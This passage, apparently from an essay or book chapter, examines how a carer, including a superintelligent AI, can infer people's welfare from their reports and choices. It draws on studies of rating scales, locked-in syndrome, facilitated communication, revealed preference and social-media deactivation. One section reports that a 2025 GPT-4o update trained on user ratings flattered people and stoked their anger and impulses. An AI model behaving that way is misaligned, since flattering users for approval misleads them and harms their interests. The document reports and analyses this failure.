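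Some apparent mistakes in people's forecasts of their feelings come from how researchers ask the question. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine and colleagues (2012) point out that people often predict how they will feel about an event, while researchers later ask how they feel in general. Someone may still be upset about an election a month later but be having a pleasant day. When the researchers asked about feelings towards the event both times, people's forecasts were much more accurate.

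The dialysis study is a reason for a hedonist to trust patients' reports of their present mood more than what healthy people imagine that mood to be. Forecasting errors matter less on the desire account, because a student who wants to live in a particular house still wants to, even if she would be just as happy elsewhere.

### When the same number means different things

People can rate their happiness differently because they feel differently or because they use the scale differently. The same is true of the ratings of laser pulses in Zhang and colleagues' pain study.

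Researchers can check whether people use a rating scale in the same way by having them all rate the same imaginary person. Suppose Ana rates her own life at 7 and Ben rates his at 6. Both then read about a man with a steady job, a bad back and few friends. Ana rates his life at 7, and Ben rates it at 4, so only Ben thinks he is doing better than the man. If each of them judges the man by the same standards as themselves, and they understand the story in the same way, Ben is probably better off than Ana despite his lower rating.

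Angelini and colleagues (2014) used this method in *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* They studied people aged 50 and over in ten European countries and found that differences in how people used the scale explained much of the variation in life satisfaction between countries. Correcting for this also changed the countries' ranking.

The numbers printed on a scale also affect answers. Schwarz and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, asked German adults how successful they had been in life, using an 11-point scale that ran from 0 to 10 for some and from −5 to +5 for others. On the first scale, 34 per cent chose one of the bottom six points, compared with 13 per cent on the second. They seem to have read 0 as a lack of success and −5 as failure, and so been more reluctant to choose a negative number.

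These problems are most serious when a carer compares different people. If someone uses a scale consistently, a fall from 7 to 4 is good evidence that something has got worse for them, even if other people use 7 to mean something different.

### Wording, company and motives

Earlier questions in a survey can affect how people judge their lives. The polling company Gallup asked Americans to place their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). For a time in 2009, interviewers asked a randomly chosen half of them about politics first. Deaton (2012), in *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans*, found that this half placed themselves more than half a step lower on average. The political questions had probably put them in a gloomier mood, since their lives were no worse. The gap largely disappeared after Gallup added a question about personal life before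 the ladder.

What people report can also depend on who is listening. *The effect of experimenter gender on autonomic and subjective responses to pain stimuli* (Aslaksen and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which 64 students received painful heat. Men reported less pain to female experimenters than to male ones, but their bodily responses showed no matching difference. The men may have played down their pain, although bodily responses are too crude a measure of pain to prove it.

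People can also exaggerate their distress to get more help. A mink that wants to swim has to push a heavy door, while a person can say "I need this badly" with almost no effort. Suppose a carer divides 100 hours of help a week between two people in proportion to how distressed they say they are. If both say 5 out of 10, each gets 50 hours. If one changes her answer to 10, she gets about 67 hours and the other gets 33. The second person then has a reason to say 10 too. If both say 10, each gets 50 hours again, but the carer can no longer judge how distressed they are from their answers.

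People seem to exaggerate symptoms when money is at stake. *Base Rates of Malingering and Symptom Exaggeration* (Mittenberg and colleagues, 2002) surveyed American neuropsychologists, who assess memory and thinking. The neuropsychologists estimated that 30 per cent of people in disability cases were probably faking or exaggerating symptoms, compared with 8 per cent in ordinary medical cases. Those figures depend on the clinicians' judgement, and some of the people they suspected may really have been ill.

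In other situations, people hide their symptoms. In *Unreported Concussion in High School Football Players* (2004), McCrea and colleagues surveyed 1,532 players. Fewer than half of those who had suffered a concussion that season had reported it. Of those who had not reported it, 41 per cent said one reason was that they did not want to leave the game.

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) uses an economic model to show that talk can be more informative when the speaker and listener want similar things. A carer that wants what is best for a person therefore has an advantage in learning from what that person says. But it has to divide its time and resources between people, which gives each of them a reason to exaggerate. It could get more honest answers from anonymous surveys that do not affect what any one person receives, if people believe the surveys are anonymous.

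Animals' cries may also influence listeners, and a cry can do this without showing exactly how distressed the animal is. Paul and Mendl note that scientists disagree about how far facial expressions and calls reveal feelings and how far they evolved as signals to others. They describe an experiment in which mother deer approached distress calls from the young of many species, including human babies.

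### Happiness in locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually after a brainstem stroke. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Healthy people might expect nearly all of them to be miserable.

Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome. It included a scale from −5, for the worst period of their lives, to +5, for the best period before they became locked in. Of the 65 people whose replies were analysed, 47 rated their lives at 0 or above, which the researchers counted as happy. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18.

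The 47 people who said they were happy were 72 per cent of those analysed but only 28 per cent of those who received the questionnaire. Seventy-seven people did not reply, and the researchers excluded another 26 for leaving out important answers. Those 26 had more pain and less education than those analysed. The study therefore shows that many people with the syndrome say they are happy, but not that most do.

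Other features of the survey may have raised the ratings. The patients needed helpers to complete the form, and some may not have wanted to upset them or seem ungrateful. As in the German survey, people may have been reluctant to choose a negative number. But if patients remembered their earlier lives as better than they were, the present would have looked worse by comparison and their ratings would have been lower.

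The patients also gave negative answers, with about half reporting severe restrictions in returning to a normal life. Only half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, which Bruno and colleagues think makes the patients' happiness harder to interpret. However, someone can value their life and still not want to risk further brain damage.

People who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer were more likely to be happy. They may have adapted, or unhappy people may have died sooner. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, so researchers need to follow the same people for years.

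Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, did this through the same association. They sent questionnaires to 197 people in 2007 and received 67 replies. Six years later, 39 of the 67 replied again, and 30 had rated their lives both times. Eleven of the 30 gave a higher rating than before, ten the same and nine a lower one. This suggests that the good ratings did not just reflect a passing mood, but 30 people are only 15 per cent of the 197 first contacted. Some of them may also have taken part in Bruno's survey, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

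*Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviewed 13 studies, including both French ones. Most found reasonably good psychological well-being, and carers and health professionals tended to rate patients' lives lower than the patients did. Depending on the study, 27 to 68 per cent of patients had thought about suicide or euthanasia.

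One of the 13 studies reduces the worry about helpers. In *Eye-tracking-based assessment suggests preserved well-being in locked-in patients* (2017), Linse and colleagues studied 11 people who were locked in by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling muscles. The patients answered by looking at a screen while a camera tracked their eyes, so nobody had to interpret their blinks.

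These patients may be happy only because they have lowered their expectations. A hedonist would say their welfare is good if they feel good, whatever the reason, while someone who judges lives by what people can do would still count the paralysis as a serious loss. The patients' reports can be accurate on either view, because they describe only how the patients feel.

A good overall rating can also hide a problem that a carer could treat. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients reported pain, and most of those 25 had not told clinical staff. The carer should ask about pain directly, even if the patient says life is good.

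### Checking whose words they are

Helpers cause a much greater problem in facilitated communication. In this method, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person, who appears to point to letters or type. It began in Australia in the 1970s and spread after it seemed to reveal unexpected abilities in people with autism, cerebral palsy or intellectual disabilities.

Courts have acted on messages typed with a facilitator's help. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* describes a girl with cerebral palsy who typed that she wanted to leave her institution and go to school, and a court allowed it. In the United States, several people appeared to type allegations of sexual abuse. If the facilitators were choosing the letters, the requests and accusations did not come from the disabled people.

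Researchers can test whether facilitated messages come from the disabled person by giving that person information the facilitator does not have. Wheeler and colleagues did so in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (1993), with 12 people from an autism programme and nine facilitators. They showed each pair pictures of familiar objects. Sometimes both people saw the same picture, and sometimes they saw different ones without knowing it. The typed answers were correct only when the facilitator had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, the answers often named the object the facilitator had seen.

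Other controlled tests had similar results. Schlosser and colleagues (2014) reviewed them in *Facilitated Communication and Authorship* and concluded that the messages came from the facilitators. Most facilitators were probably sincere. In *Clever Hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow asked volunteers to help a partner answer simple questions by sensing tiny movements in the partner's fingers. The partner never heard the questions, yet the volunteers usually produced the right answers and gave the partner part of the credit.

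Some researchers still defend the method. The 2023 study *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* argues that users influence the style of what they type. But a facilitator might write differently for different people based on her own idea of their personalities. A difference in style is therefore weaker evidence than a correct answer that the facilitator could not have known.

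These tests show that this method did not convey what nonspeaking people may still have to say. The same doubt does not arise when a person types without help or uses an eye tracker.

An AI carer could make the same error as the facilitators. Suppose a paralysed man can make only a few signals, and the carer completes his sentences by predicting what he means. If its predictions are fluent enough, it might mistake its own guesses for his report. It could check by having someone tell him a fact the carer does not know, then seeing whether he can pass it on.

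### What respecting a report requires

People who cannot report how they feel may still be suffering. The International Association for the Study of Pain had to allow for this when it revised its definition of pain in 2020. The 1979 definition referred to how people describe their pain. According to *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain*, critics objected that it did not apply to infants or to people with dementia who cannot describe what they feel.

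The new definition of pain covers any unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. According to the notes to the definition, summarised in *Don't tell me, show me*, a person's report of pain should be respected, and activity in sensory neurons is not enough to establish that someone is in pain. *A systematic review of neurophysiological sensing for the assessment of acute pain* quotes another note, which describes speech as "only one of several behaviours to express pain" and adds that people and other animals may be in pain even if they cannot communicate.

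We can respect a report without treating it as an exact measurement. A patient who rates her pain at 8 may not be in more pain than one who rates it at 6, and either might be exaggerating to get a drug. But doctors should not dismiss a patient's pain just because they cannot find an injury. *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?* explains that the 1979 definition was meant to counter this habit among doctors.

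A report of pain is much better evidence that someone is in pain than silence is evidence that they are not. If a man who cannot speak starts hitting the side of his face every evening, his carer should have a dentist look at his teeth.

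## When people's words and choices disagree

If a tenant talks of moving to the coast but keeps renewing his city lease, a carer could go by what he says and help him move, or go by the renewals and leave him where he is. Many economists would treat the renewals as better evidence of what he wants.

### The case for trusting choices

In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson set out to explain what people buy without assuming anything about how much satisfaction they get from it. Under his theory of revealed preference, a shopper who can afford either of two baskets of goods and buys one reveals that she prefers it to the other.

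This works only if her choices are consistent. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who chooses *x* when *y* is available must never choose *y* when *x* is available. Suppose tea and coffee both cost £2 a packet, and a shopper spends £12 on four packets of tea and two of coffee. She could have bought two of tea and four of coffee for the same money. Later, tea falls to £1 and coffee rises to £3, and she spends £14 on two packets of tea and four of coffee. She could have bought her old basket again for £10, so no fixed ranking of the two baskets fits both purchases.

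Samuelson wanted to predict what people would buy, but economists also use revealed preference to judge whether people are better off. They do this partly because people usually know more about their own lives than an official does. It is also harder for people to exaggerate what they want through choices than through words, because paying for something means giving something up. And an observer who relies on people's choices has less room to impose their own idea of a good life. Dawkins reasons similarly when she defines what animals want by what they do.

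### Duty, habit and framing

Amartya Sen argued in his essay *Rational Fools* (1977) that people sometimes knowingly choose what is worse for them, which he called commitment. If a woman campaigns against torture partly to relieve the distress she feels when she hears about it, Sen would call her motive sympathy. If hearing about torture does not upset her, but she gives up her evenings to campaign because she thinks it is wrong, she is acting from commitment. Her choice then shows what she values, but not that campaigning makes her own life go better.

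Good manners can make sensible choices look inconsistent. In one of Sen's later examples, a guest who would like an apple takes nothing when only one is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. She has chosen nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing, which breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, though her wants are not confused.

Habit can also make people's choices a poor guide to their welfare. A tenant may sign his lease each spring because the form arrives and he has always signed it. A carer who saw only the signature could not tell whether he signed out of habit or because he likes the city.

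Behavioural economists, who study how real decisions depart from standard theory, raise a different problem, which is that people's choices can change with how the options are presented. For example, people usually want about twice as much money to give up something they own as they would pay to get it. Experiments have found this "endowment effect" with coffee mugs and lottery tickets.

The gap can be much larger for social media. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) describes a survey that asked some Americans how much they would pay to use a platform for a month, and others how much they would want to give it up. Among Facebook users, the median answers were $5 to use it and $99 to give it up.

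These questions were hypothetical, so the answers are, strictly speaking, stated preferences. Sunstein also thinks some people gave low prices to protest the idea of being charged for something that had always been free. Others may have given low prices honestly because they think their time on the platform is wasted. Neither figure is clearly what Facebook is worth to its users.

### Ranking options when choices conflict

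An economist who wants to respect people's choices has to decide what to do when those choices conflict. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes ranking *x* above *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If the person sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, the rule leaves the two unranked.

Suppose one woman has both of the median valuations from Sunstein's survey. She would pay up to $5 for a month of Facebook if she did not have it, and would want at least $99 to give it up if she did. We can compare the month with different sums of money:

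| Sum | If she starts without Facebook | If she starts with Facebook | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | She pays it to get Facebook | She refuses it and keeps Facebook | Facebook above $4 |
| $50 | She keeps the money | She refuses it and keeps Facebook | None |
| $100 | She keeps the money | She takes it and leaves Facebook | $100 above Facebook |

Under weak assumptions, the ranking never forms a cycle, with *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a person's choices. If someone's choices satisfy the weak axiom, the rule gives the same answer as Samuelson's theory. Bernheim points out that in that case a single choice between two things is enough to rank them.

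A carer who follows the rule avoids guessing, but may be left with little to go on. In the example, the carer cannot use the rule to decide whether the woman would be better off with Facebook or with any sum from about $5 to $99. Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements that rank more options. A carer might, for instance, ignore a choice the woman made after misreading the price, but would need evidence other than her choices to know that she had misread it.

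Consistent mistakes are a more serious problem, because the rule detects a mistake only when people don't always make it. If a man always buys a worthless remedy when an effective medicine is on the same shelf, the rule ranks the remedy above the medicine.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants

Even a superintelligent carer could not solve these problems just by watching people for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to work out both what people want and where they go wrong.

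One way to explain someone's behaviour is to divide it into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, gives a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. The planner, *p*, turns those wants into actions, and includes any biases the person has. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π, so *p*(*R*) = π. The carer can observe π but has to infer both *p* and *R*.

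1. Suppose that *p* and *R* are the true planner and reward function, so *p*(*R*) = π.
2. Define an opposite planner, −*p*, which responds to any set of wants as *p* would respond to the reverse of those wants. In symbols, −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*).
3. Now give the opposite planner the opposite wants. By the definition, −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = π.
4. The two explanations therefore predict exactly the same behaviour in every situation, although they disagree completely about what the person wants.

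For example, imagine a man who could phone his sister every evening but always watches television instead. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of television | Value of phoning | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Does what he values most |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Does what he values least |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Watches television whatever he wants |

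A carer who accepted the rational explanation might buy him a bigger screen, while one who accepted the anti-rational explanation might take the television away.

More experiments would not help, because the proof already assumes that the carer knows what the man would do in every possible situation. If he would press a lever 30 times to turn the television on, the rational explanation is that he wants it very much, and the anti-rational one is that he very much wants to avoid it but works hard to get it anyway. The same doubt applies in principle to the mink that pushed heavy doors to reach a pool.

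When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the planner and the wants takes only a few extra instructions, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one.

Choosing the simplest explanation may even lead us to a bad one. A sensible account of the man might be that he loves his sister, gets tired after work and puts things off. To make predictions from it, we would have to specify how tired he gets and how strongly he puts things off. To explain his behaviour as indifference, we only have to list what he does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible accounts will usually be more complex than explanations like this, though they do not prove it.

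Hardly anyone would take the anti-rational explanation seriously, but evolution alone doesn't rule it out. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so an animal that wanted to starve and always failed would eat as much, and leave as many offspring, as one that wanted to live. Evolution is evidence against the explanation only if we assume that wants generally produce behaviour that helps satisfy them.

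That is a reasonable assumption, and people probably make it partly because they know from their own experience that they usually reach for what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative assumptions". They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. The proof therefore shows that a carer must assume something about how wants lead to actions before it can learn anything about wants from behaviour, but not that nobody can know what other people want.

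Looking inside a person's head may help, but it also takes interpretation. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She decides to match his bet, which is sensible under either of two opposite goals. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he will.

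If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if the program's parts did what their labels suggest, and brains have no labels. Most people would instead watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. If she folds a winning hand, they would conclude that she wants him to win, which again assumes that she acts on her wants.

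### Whether speech helps

The proof also applies to what people say, because speaking is a kind of behaviour. If the carer asks the man and he says he loves television, the carer still has to assume that he means what he says.

This assumption is reasonable for people in general because words get their meaning from how people use them. If everyone who wanted water asked for "sand", then "sand" would mean water. One person can lie or misuse a word, but a whole community could not keep asking for the opposite of what it wanted without changing what the words meant.

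Once a carer makes this assumption, what the man says can settle questions that his other behaviour leaves open. He might say that he means to phone his sister every evening but falls asleep in front of the television. The carer then has reason to think he is failing to do what he wants, and could offer to remind him at seven o'clock.

The carer also has to make the less safe assumption that the person in care understands himself. People can misjudge their feelings, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe evidence that people's judgements of their own values and decisions are unstable too. People's reports of their values can change with the order of the questions. In one set of experiments, people disagreed about which of two answers was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. People also miss some of their own biases.

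These findings are reasons to ask more than once and in different ways. A person's explanation of a choice is still more useful than silence, because the carer can check it. If the man says he forgets to phone, the carer can remind him and see whether he then does.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Social media is a good test of these assumptions, because many people spend hours a day on it and say they would rather not. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections.

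Researchers recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked each for the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their account. To encourage honest answers, the researchers set their offer independently of the user's answer, and it took effect only if it at least matched the price the user had named. Users who asked for too much could miss an offer they would have liked, and those who asked for too little might have to leave Facebook for less than it was worth to them. The median price was $100.

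The researchers then randomly chose whom to pay among the people who had asked for less than $102. More than 90 per cent of the paid group stayed off Facebook. This freed about an hour a day on average, and they spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also knew less about the news.

Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary), which would move someone from the middle of the range to just above about 54 per cent of people. The improvement appeared in surveys about happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. Answers to brief daily text messages also improved slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

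About 80 per cent of the paid group agreed that leaving Facebook had been good for them. Several weeks after the experiment, the group was using the Facebook app 22 per cent less than the comparison group. Yet most still wanted a substantial payment to stay away for another four weeks. Their time off had lowered the amount they asked for by at most 14 per cent.

Sunstein asks why anyone would demand about $86 to repeat a month off Facebook that had made them happier. Some people may have remembered the price they gave before and adjusted it only slightly. Others may not have noticed such a small improvement or connected it with leaving Facebook. People may also care about things that do not make them happier, such as following politics and keeping up with friends, and could sensibly accept slightly more anxiety in return.

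A hedonist would give more weight to the improvement in mood, while someone who thinks welfare is getting what one wants might give more weight to the price. Allcott and colleagues say they are not sure which should count as the measure of welfare.

A later and much larger experiment, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), also found small improvements. Before the 2020 American election, the researchers paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to leave the platform, some for six weeks and the rest for one. Six weeks off Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations compared with one week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

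Phone data showed that people who left Instagram shifted all of that time to other apps, and people who left Facebook shifted most of it. The experiment therefore mainly compared these platforms with other things people do on their phones. It provides little evidence about how people would feel if they spent the time outdoors or with friends.

### Limits people set for themselves

People's choices can also conflict with each other, as when they use social media but act to limit that use. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Some received a tool that let them set a daily time limit for each app on their phones. A new limit took effect the next day, and the phone blocked the app once its time had run out.

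Of the people with the tool, 89 per cent chose to set a limit. The group with the tool used social media for 22 minutes a day less than the comparison group, or about 16 per cent less, and would pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone who expected to stop scrolling when they planned to would have no reason to pay for it.

The researchers guided people through setting their limits, so fewer would probably have used the tool if they had found it on their own. But the fall in use lasted 12 weeks, so people probably weren't just trying out something new.

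In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks, and use fell by 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, these people were still using social media about 8 per cent less than the comparison group, so part of their earlier use was probably habit.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that people would use social media 31 per cent less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no problems with self-control. These problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

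The estimate depends on a normative assumption. Suppose a woman sets a 30-minute limit on Monday but wants to keep scrolling past it on Tuesday. These choices conflict, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule would not rank one above the other. The model treats her plan as what she really wants and the extra scrolling as a lapse. That is plausible for most people, especially if they pay to be held to the plan, but a plan can also be a mistake. Someone might set a strict limit in a moment of guilt and then miss a conversation that mattered to them.

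People can also use something too much and still be better off having it. A person who wishes they spent an hour a day on social media instead of two may still value the first hour highly. Allcott and colleagues estimated the loss from poor self-control at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, far less than the prices people ask to leave a platform altogether.

### Platforms that users would pay to remove

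In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found another reason people may use something they dislike. They asked more than 1,000 American college students in an experiment how much they valued TikTok and Instagram in three situations, each lasting four weeks. The students knew that their answers could lead to real payments.

| Situation | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
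|---|---|---|
| The user leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The user leaves, and the researchers ask the other participants on campus to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants on campus leave, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The bottom row suggests that the average user of either platform would be better off if that platform disappeared from campus, although an economist who looked only at the top row would conclude that both platforms make their users better off. Students who did not use the platforms were often willing to pay for this disappearance too, including 83 per cent of those who did not use TikTok.

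Many users apparently stay because everyone else is there. The researchers asked users who would prefer the platform gone from their campus why they still used it. Among them, fear of missing out was the main reason for 40 per cent of TikTok users and 76 per cent of Instagram users. Sunstein compares this to a party that a guest would prefer the host to cancel. If it goes ahead, the guest will still attend, because staying at home could offend the host or mean losing touch with friends.

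A student can use Instagram and wish it did not exist without contradicting herself. Deciding alone, she can use it or leave while others stay, but she cannot choose a campus without it. A carer that could offer to close the platform for everyone would learn whether students want that, which it could not learn by watching individual users.

Averages can hide disagreement here too. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on having the platform on campus, but only 46 per cent of Instagram users did. If a carer closed Instagram because the average user would pay $6 to see it go, the carer would act against the wishes of a large share of users.

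The students' direct answers did not always match these prices. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked them whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said yes. Instagram was therefore the less popular of the two by this measure, although the prices had ranked TikTok lower. The prices concerned one campus for four weeks, while the direct question concerned the whole world, so someone might enjoy a month's break from TikTok without wanting to abolish it.

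College students may also worry more than other people about missing out. But the experiment did not find this pattern for every app. Only 5 per cent of participants said they would prefer a world without Maps, which people use to find their way rather than to keep up with one another.

### An AI tuned to momentary approval

Users of an AI can choose responses that they would not want it to keep giving. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring responses more likely. For an update to GPT-4o released in April 2025, it added a training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

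According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

Before the release, OpenAI had let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

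OpenAI thinks that several changes it made at once, not just the ratings, together weakened the main score that had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it does not include the data outsiders would need to measure how much the ratings contributed.

A thumbs-up is good evidence that someone liked a response when they read it, but much weaker evidence that the response was good for them, because they rate it before acting on its advice. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

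Judging an AI by people's long-term satisfaction should help when they come to regret advice they liked at first, but it would not help in the case of Bob, whom an AI converted to conspiracy theories, because his satisfaction would count in the AI's favour.

### Predicting people from their choices and their instructions

An AI that acts for someone has to learn what they want, either from what they tell it or from what they have done. Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, using choices between lotteries.

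The researchers analysed data from 267 American adults. Each participant made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a guaranteed payment or a chance of a larger one. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices. The researchers paid each participant according to one randomly selected choice, made by either the participant or an AI, so participants had good reason to write useful instructions.

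For each person, Ellis and Huang set up two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. They gave one copy the person's 13 earlier choices and the other only the written instructions. Both then predicted the 13 new choices.

| What the AI had to go on | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65 per cent |
| The person's written instructions | 71 per cent |
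| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73 per cent |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74 per cent |

The advantage of choices over instructions is statistically significant but small, at three percentage points, or less than half a question out of 13. The model was right 65 per cent of the time without any information about the person, which accounts for most of its accuracy.

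The AI did about as well when it saw only two of a person's earlier choices as when it saw their instructions, provided the choices were not easy ones. Easy questions revealed less, presumably because nearly everyone answered them the same way.

People's instructions seem to have done worse because people had trouble describing their preferences, not because words cannot describe them. When Claude wrote instructions from a person's 13 choices, a second copy of Claude predicted the new choices about as well from those instructions as from the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were about six times as long as the human ones.

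The result depended on which model wrote the instructions. Ellis and Huang repeated the test with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and its instructions led to correct predictions only 71 per cent of the time. When GPT-5.4 used Claude's instructions instead, it reached 74 per cent, so the weakness was in the instructions it had written.

Choices had the greatest advantage for people whose decisions departed from the standard economic theory of risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $40. If both chances are divided by four, the options become a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $40. Many people then switch to the $40, although under the theory they should still prefer the $30, because dividing both chances by the same number does not change which option is better.

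The experiment gave people four chances to show patterns like this. Each time someone did, predictions from their instructions became about 4.1 percentage points less accurate, compared with 2.6 for predictions from their choices. These people may have had more complicated preferences that were harder to put into words.

Choices gave more accurate predictions than instructions for 46 per cent of participants, less accurate ones for 28 per cent, and equally accurate ones for the rest. Participants could not reliably tell which worked better for them. When the researchers asked them to choose one of the two AIs to act for them, 56 per cent picked the more accurate one, excluding ties. That is not statistically distinguishable from the 50 per cent expected from guessing, though a study of this size could miss a slight ability to choose well.

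Ellis and Huang measured how well an AI predicted later choices, not how well it served anyone's welfare. Suppose a man misunderstands small probabilities and makes the same mistake in both sets of lotteries. An AI that copies his mistake scores well. If he had written "pick whichever pays more on average", an AI that followed his instruction would score lower, even if he would have been glad of the result. The test therefore favours choices over written instructions when people repeat their mistakes.

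Lotteries also give people little chance to use the advantages of speech. A person's reasons, memories and obligations matter far less to a choice between two gambles than to a choice between two nursing homes. Ellis and Huang suggest that future research look at cases where people's words and choices might differ, for instance because people give in to temptation. They note that it may then be unclear which reflects what the person truly prefers.

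AI models differ in how they resolve conflicts between a person's words and choices. Ellis and Huang gave AI models a person's choices and instructions, and looked at questions where the choices favoured one lottery and the instructions favoured the other. On these questions, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-5.4.

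## Which evidence a superintelligent carer should trust

Whether an AI should follow people's instructions or their earlier choices when the two conflict depends on what it is meant to do for them. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things it could follow:

1. Instructions: what the person tells it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: what the person means by those instructions.
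3. Revealed preferences: what the person's behaviour shows they prefer.
4. Informed preferences: what the person would want if they were rational and informed.
5. Interests: what is objectively best for the person.
6. Values: what the AI morally ought to do, as the person or society defines it.

Hardly anyone defends following instructions literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. An AI that followed his intentions would have left his food alone. But intentions can also be based on mistakes, and a carer that acts much faster than people can speak would face many decisions about which nobody had formed an intention. Most of the debate is therefore about the other four.

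### Learning from everything people do

Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) lists three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes for AI. The machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

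"Behaviour" here includes speech. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts requests, commands and permissions as evidence, along with choices, failures to act and the objects people make. This approach is attractive mainly because the carer ignores no evidence and, when unsure what people want, has a reason to let them switch it off and to avoid changing things whose value it does not know.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show how a machine could combine such different kinds of evidence. They treat everything a person does as a choice from a set of options, including options the person never listed. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that what it was about to do was worse than stopping. The probability of each choice depends on its value to the person:

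P(choice) = exp(β × value of that choice) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The number β represents how reliably people choose what they want. If β is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best option. The value of a sentence is the value of what the robot would do in response.

Suppose a man says he wants to stop smoking but keeps buying cigarettes. The carer starts with even odds that he wants to stop, and gives the outcome he wants a value of 1 and the other a value of 0. It sets β at 2 for what he says and 1 for what he buys. His statement multiplies the odds that he wants to stop by about 7.4 (e²), and each purchase divides them by about 2.7 (e).

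| Evidence | Probability that he wants to stop |
|---|---|
| His statement alone | 88 per cent |
| His statement and one purchase | 73 per cent |
| His statement and two purchases | 50 per cent |
| His statement and five purchases | 5 per cent |
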